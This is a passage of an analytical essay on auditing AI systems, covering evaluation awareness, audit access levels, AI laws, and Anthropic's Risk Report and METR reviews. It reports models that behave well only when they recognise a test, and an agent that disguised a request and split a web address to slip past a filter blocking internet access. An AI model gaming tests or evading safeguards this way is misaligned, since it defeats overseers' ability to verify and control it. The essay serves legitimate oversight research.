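*Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* raises the practical objection that identifying all the relevant mechanisms is much harder than people often assume, and uses the arrhythmia drugs as one example. The objection is at least as strong for language models, where an explanation may cover only a small part of the computation.

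The smoking example is a much weaker guide to systems that can recognise a test. Epidemiologists could rely on the correlation partly because smoke affects the lungs the same way whether or not anyone is keeping records. An auditor of a model that might behave differently under observation lacks that assurance and needs evidence about mechanisms instead. A plausible explanation of the model's good behaviour isn't enough, because it may be plausible both that the model has good aims and that it recognises the test.

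### Internal findings that need behaviour

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) discuss attempts to find beliefs, desires and intentions inside language models. They argue that researchers can't tell what an internal state is until they have seen what the system does in many different situations.

A probe may find a pattern of activations that separates statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false. The pattern could represent belief, or it could represent what philosophers call acceptance, which means treating something as true for a particular purpose. A defence lawyer may accept during a trial that a client is innocent without believing it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one situation to another, while acceptance changes with what is at stake. A single probe reading can't distinguish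 the two, so researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe what the model does.

Friedman and Duede use an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense objects through an electric field, and when two meet, they adjust their fields to avoid interfering with each other. Researchers studied this response using signals that covered the whole fish. When they watched fish hunting, they realised that prey produce much narrower signals. They then tried narrow signals in the laboratory and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

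For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend varying the training, instructions, prompts, available tools and earlier conversation. They also ask for severe tests, meaning tests that the system would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis being tested were false. This is a good standard, but evaluation awareness makes tests less severe. Suppose one model in ten would do serious harm in use, and that a test passes 99% of good models and 5% of harmful ones. After a pass, the chance that a model is harmful falls from 10% to 0.6%. If harmful models recognise the test 80% of the time and then behave well, they pass 81% of the time, and the chance falls only to 8.3%.

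Varying the situation restores some of the test's severity if it includes situations that the model can't distinguish from real use. Friedman and Duede recognise that a model might change its behaviour when it detects observation, but leave open how to design tests that allow for this. They also caution that behaviour in one context may not continue in another, and for a model that recognises tests, real use is another context. One way to create a situation that the model can't distinguish from real use is to alter its internal representation of being in a test. A behavioural test may therefore need internal work to make it severe, just as an internal finding needs behaviour to give it meaning.

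### Evidence that persuades

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from internals alone is unlikely to convince enough people to take costly action, such as withdrawing a model. Suppose a deception probe fires much more often when a model gets a fake opportunity to escape. Specialists might be alarmed, but most executives and officials have no way to judge what the reading means, whereas they would understand a record of the model copying itself to another computer.

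The essay allows some exceptions. Internal evidence could be convincing if, for example, a tool revealed malicious reasoning that also predicted what the model did next. Internal methods can also lead investigators to an input on which the model does something plainly harmful. Redwood Research warns against searching too hard for such an input, because with enough effort an investigator might make any model look bad.

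The essay makes this prediction about people without testing it in an experiment. The prediction is consistent with Anthropic's investigation of Mythos 5, in which the investigators treated internal readouts as inconclusive on their own. But they were specialists, so the case is weak evidence of how a government or a company board would react.

The argument about persuasion still holds if a model can recognise tests, but its consequences are worse. A model that misbehaves only when nobody can catch it will produce the evidence decision-makers want only after the damage is done, if at all. Their preference for behavioural evidence would then be an institutional weakness rather than a sign that such evidence is better. Redwood Research suggests that advance commitments could help, possibly including a binding contract that takes effect when a detection method gives a certain result. To agree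 on sensible terms, the parties would need to know the method's false-alarm rate.

Decision-makers also don't need the same proof for every action. Williamson distinguishes establishing a causal claim from acting on it as a precaution, which can be reasonable when the action has little downside or doing nothing could cause serious harm. Suppose a hidden objective would cause $50 million of damage. A month of extra monitoring that costs $1 million and would prevent the damage is worth paying for if the probability of a hidden objective exceeds 2%. If only withdrawing the model would prevent the damage, at a cost of $40 million, the probability would have to exceed 80%. An internal readout that raised the probability from 1% to 10% would justify the monitoring but not the withdrawal.

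## What an audit may claim under present law and access

An auditor who has examined the bank's loan program has to sign a statement that the bank, a regulator and refused applicants may all rely on. "The program decided these 200 files correctly" needs much less evidence than "the program ignores the district". The evidence an auditor can gather depends on what the supplier permits or the law compels.

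### What further access adds

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, partly because an auditor who sees only the final output can't study a system's parts separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb, the model may have refused, or a filter may have blocked the request before the model received it. If the developer later sells the model without the filter, the audit of the whole product provides little evidence about how the new product will behave. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

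Each kind of access allows techniques that black-box access does not.

| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Run test sets and search for harmful outputs by trying inputs |
| Grey-box, such as the probability of each possible next word | Use the probabilities to guide that search |
| De facto white-box | Run any process on the model, including fine-tuning and altering activations, without being able to copy the weights |
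| Full white-box | Do all of this and copy the weights |
| Outside-the-box | Check the training data, source code, methods and the developer's own test results |

White-box searches are faster because they can use gradients, which indicate how the output would respond to a small change in each number inside the model. An auditor can use them to choose which changes to a prompt to try, instead of relying on trial and error. In the table, full white-box access adds only the ability to copy the weights to what de facto white-box access allows. A developer who fears theft could therefore allow nearly every technique and still keep the model on its own computers.

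An auditor who is allowed to use a technique may still find nothing with it. In AuditBench, the white-box tools did hardly better on average than plain conversation. Casper and colleagues wrote two years before that experiment, and they argued about what access makes possible, not how often current tools succeed.

### The case for queries as the minimum

Cen and Alur start from three considerations that weigh against giving an auditor more access: the developer's trade secrets, security and privacy, and the auditor's limited money and expertise. They conclude that every auditor should have at least black-box access. The supplier might show the bank's auditor source code that differs from the version in use, but when the auditor submits a file, the decision certainly comes from the program. The auditor can also run such tests before release and on cases that haven't yet occurred.

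An auditor can answer some legal questions from outcomes alone. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor to check hiring software for bias before its first use and every year after that. The auditor checks whether the software's results differ between protected groups, which requires counting the results but not knowing what rule produced them.

Cen and Alur accept that black-box access isn't always enough. To decide how much more access an auditor needs, they propose treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, as a court does, and whoever wants to overturn it carries the burden of proof. If the law presumes that the bank's program ignores the district, a critic can overturn that presumption with one pair of files that differ only in the district and get different decisions. If the law presumes that a chatbot gives harmful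 answers at least 1% of the time, the developer can overturn that with 299 independent trials that produce no harmful answers, as in Kaur's calculation.

Under the same framework, testing stops being useful if a model recognises every test. Suppose the law presumed that the model has a hidden objective and behaves well whenever it recognises a test. The model would then pass every test, just as one with no hidden objective would, so no number of clean tests could rebut the presumption. If the law instead presumed that the model has no hidden objective, the same record would leave that presumption in place. The presumption alone would decide the case unless the developer, under the first presumption, or the critic, under the second, had another kind of evidence.

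The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose what access they had, and to have more access where the stakes call for more scrutiny. Cen and Alur would add grey-box access or outside information where a question requires it. But they think full access to the development process is often unnecessary, because an audit that many companies must undergo can't be tailored to each system.

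### The audit gap

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that governments have begun to require assurances that no auditor can check with the access available. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. For each one they estimated *A*, the level of access that the accepted evidence assumes, and *V*, the level that independent evaluators routinely get. They call the difference between them the audit gap. They rated a document green if *V* was at least as high as *A*, amber if special access arrangements could close the gap, and red if closing it would take access that evaluators don't have at scale.

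Their position on behavioural evidence is more moderate than the title suggests. They consider it enough to show that a model has an ability, and to set bounds on bias or on how well a system copes with specified disturbances, but not enough to show that a model has no hidden objective or doesn't deceive. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit combined with a questionnaire, gets the best rating because behavioural evidence is enough for most of what it covers.

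The ratings depend heavily on judgement. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 rows against the original legal texts and used secondary sources for the others. They gave Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 the same value of *A* (behavioural evidence plus documents) and applied one rule for *V* to every row. By their own definition, the two laws should therefore have the same colour, but Article 55 is amber and SB 53 is red. Their table has three red rows, but they report four, apparently because they counted a vetoed Californian bill twice.

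Seth and Sankarapu's worked example explains why they rate SB 53 red. The law requires a report on catastrophic risks. They reason that such a report means little unless the developer can establish that the model has no hidden objective, so they rate the law by whether anyone could verify that. A lawyer could reply that the law requires only a report, and that filing one satisfies it. Seth and Sankarapu concede that many of these instruments may deliberately require a careful process instead of a proven result, as regulators do in other fields. The remaining gap is the risk that the public will mistake a completed process for a proven result.

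### Article 55 and SB 53

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models. Providers must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and must conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke failures. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The article does not require mechanistic evidence or proof that a model has no hidden objective. But the state of the art changes, so a regulator could come to expect methods that examine a model's internals if they became reliable. Article 92 lets the European Commission request access to a model, including its source code, for its own evaluations.

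SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including a model evading its developer's control. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law doesn't specify a test, and it lets a developer proceed without any outside evaluator as long as it discloses this.

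SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties, although Seth and Sankarapu write that the law has none. A developer that wrote "our model has no hidden objective" after running tests that found none might take on a legal risk that it would avoid by describing the tests instead.

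### One developer's argument

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic tries to show carefully that a problem is probably absent. One of the report's eight main claims is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely. Misalignment means that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend, and pervasive misalignment would appear across a wide range of situations. Anthropic supports the claim with four sub-claims.

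| Basis | Conclusion about such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experiments with training designed to produce misaligned models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The training that the current models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of the current models | Unlikely |

None of the four checks is enough on its own to support "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on combining them, which works well if their errors are independent. Suppose a model starts with a 20% chance of being severely misaligned, and each check would miss such a model 20% of the time but never flag a good one. After four independent clean checks, the chance is 0.04%. Now suppose that one in ten severely misaligned models can pass every check. The chance after four clean checks is then about 2.5%, and more checks of the same kind would barely lower it.

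The argument therefore relies on another of the eight claims, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. If that claim is wrong, the good record of earlier models and the current assessment could both mislead in the same way.

Much of the evidence is behavioural, but the Risk Report also draws on internal readings. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news report, a Mythos 5 agent had to extract data from a public web page although its rules forbade internet access. After the system blocked its first attempt, the agent described a second request as a harmless connection test in its reasoning, and split the web address into pieces to get it past the filter. A natural language autoencoder's description of its activations indicated that it was deliberately looking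 for a way around the restriction. The split address had already suggested evasion, and the reading confirmed it. The reading is evidence that a fault was present, but to support a claim that no such fault exists, Anthropic would need to know how often the same tool misses such intentions.

Anthropic makes a weaker claim about misalignment that appears only in particular situations. It claims that the expected harm is low, but not that such misalignment is unlikely to exist. It lists four limitations: covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, and situational misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. The first two would weaken several of the supporting arguments.

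Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic also raised its overall rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic published the Risk Report before reviewing the transcripts of the UK AISI incident, and its assessment of them came out in October.

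Some faults lie in how a company deploys a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in safeguards that the company had overlooked. Anthropic used a model to search the affected conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic corrected its February report and said that other unknown issues of this kind were now more likely. Testing the model or reading its activations wouldn't have revealed that a filter was off for one group of users. An auditor would have needed outside-the-box access to the company's deployment records.

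### Outside evaluators in 2026

Outside reviewers have worked under very different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for the evaluator METR, using only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Two weeks later, for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also supplied extensive non-public data. It could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on the redacted material.

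In the second review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The two reviews covered different questions, so comparing them can't show how much the extra data helped, but it does show that readers need to know a review's terms as well as its verdict.

By September, leading companies had promised outside evaluators access to their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) addresses how to make the results useful. Even with full access, evaluators must find the few transcripts that matter among a million, and they need tools with measured error rates to study activations. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress raised a similar concern in a follow-up letter to Anthropic. The office had asked for evidence beyond transcripts to rule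 out that a model could argue itself out of a correct conclusion. In the letter, it pointed out that Mythos 5 had done this and that the earliest incident in Anthropic's response had gone undetected for about three months.

Preparing for an outside review can produce evidence before the reviewers begin. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's July search found three incidents but missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed these runs while collecting transcripts for METR. The runs contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to a real system in January 2026. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, and a first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer reading by Claude. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

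Rediscovering all four incidents is a useful but small check on the search. A search that catches 47% of incidents would catch all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴), so the result is compatible with a search that misses about half. All four also came from tests built by the same company, and a different kind of incident might be harder to recognise.

### The costs of deeper access

Each additional person who can copy a model's weights increases the risk of theft. To limit this risk, Casper and colleagues propose secure rooms on the developer's premises, software that lets auditors run their methods remotely, and legal duties of confidentiality like those of auditors in other industries. Seth and Sankarapu propose putting the model in a sealed computing environment where an evaluator can repeat the developer's analyses but can't remove anything. They judge this feasible for models with 7 to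 70 billion parameters but still aspirational for the largest.

The proposed trial would draw evidence from a probe, activation patching, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. The evaluator would set minimum results in advance and publish the outcome even if the analyses failed. The probe would need an AUC of at least 0.95, which is a weak guarantee because a probe with that score could still miss all deception at every false-alarm rate below 5%.

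The trial also couldn't test the claims that concern Seth and Sankarapu most. Each claim in the trial must take the form "the model reliably does this in that context", and an evaluator must be able to settle it with fresh examples. Their example is refusing to help with biological weapons. "The model has no hidden objective" doesn't fit the form, because nobody has examples that would settle it. They say that if such trials fail, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

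Expertise is also scarce. The four evaluators that Seth and Sankarapu describe are mostly American or British, although they would help enforce laws from many countries. A developer that learns which probe the evaluators use could train its model so that the probe gives the expected reading, so the evaluators would need to keep developing new methods.

### Wording a conclusion

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 report, is a useful model. For each claim, METR separately rates whether it had adequate information, whether the analysis was rigorous, and whether it agrees. Readers can then distinguish claims METR accepts on good evidence from claims it accepts despite the developer's poor argument.

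The same care can go into a single sentence. The examples below assume that the trials are independent.

| Evidence | A statement that fits | A statement that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| 200 past loan decisions that agree with rule A | "The decisions on these files agree with rule A" | "The program uses rule A" |
| 1,000 random pairs of files that differ only in the district, with the same decision in each pair | "The district changed no decision in 1,000 pairs, so it probably affects fewer than 0.3% of similar applicants" | "The program never considers the district" |
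| 3,000 conversations with a language model and no sabotage | "We saw no failures in these conditions" | "The model has no hidden objective" |
| No finding by a tool that detected 58% of planted behaviours | "We found nothing with a tool that misses 42% of planted behaviours and an unknown share of natural ones" | "The model has no hidden behaviours" |
| A complete reading of the two-weight network, with *w*₂ = 0 | "The district affects no decision by this version" | "The supplier's next version will ignore the district" |

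The auditor can make the firm claim of absence in the last row because the reading covered the whole computation. An honest report on the conversations in the third row would need more than one sentence: "We held 3,000 conversations with this version in November through the public interface and saw no sabotage. If ordinary use resembles these conversations, sabotage probably occurs in fewer than 0.1% of them. We did not measure whether the model recognised them as tests." A buyer who needs stronger assurance would then know to ask for an experiment that measures this recognition.
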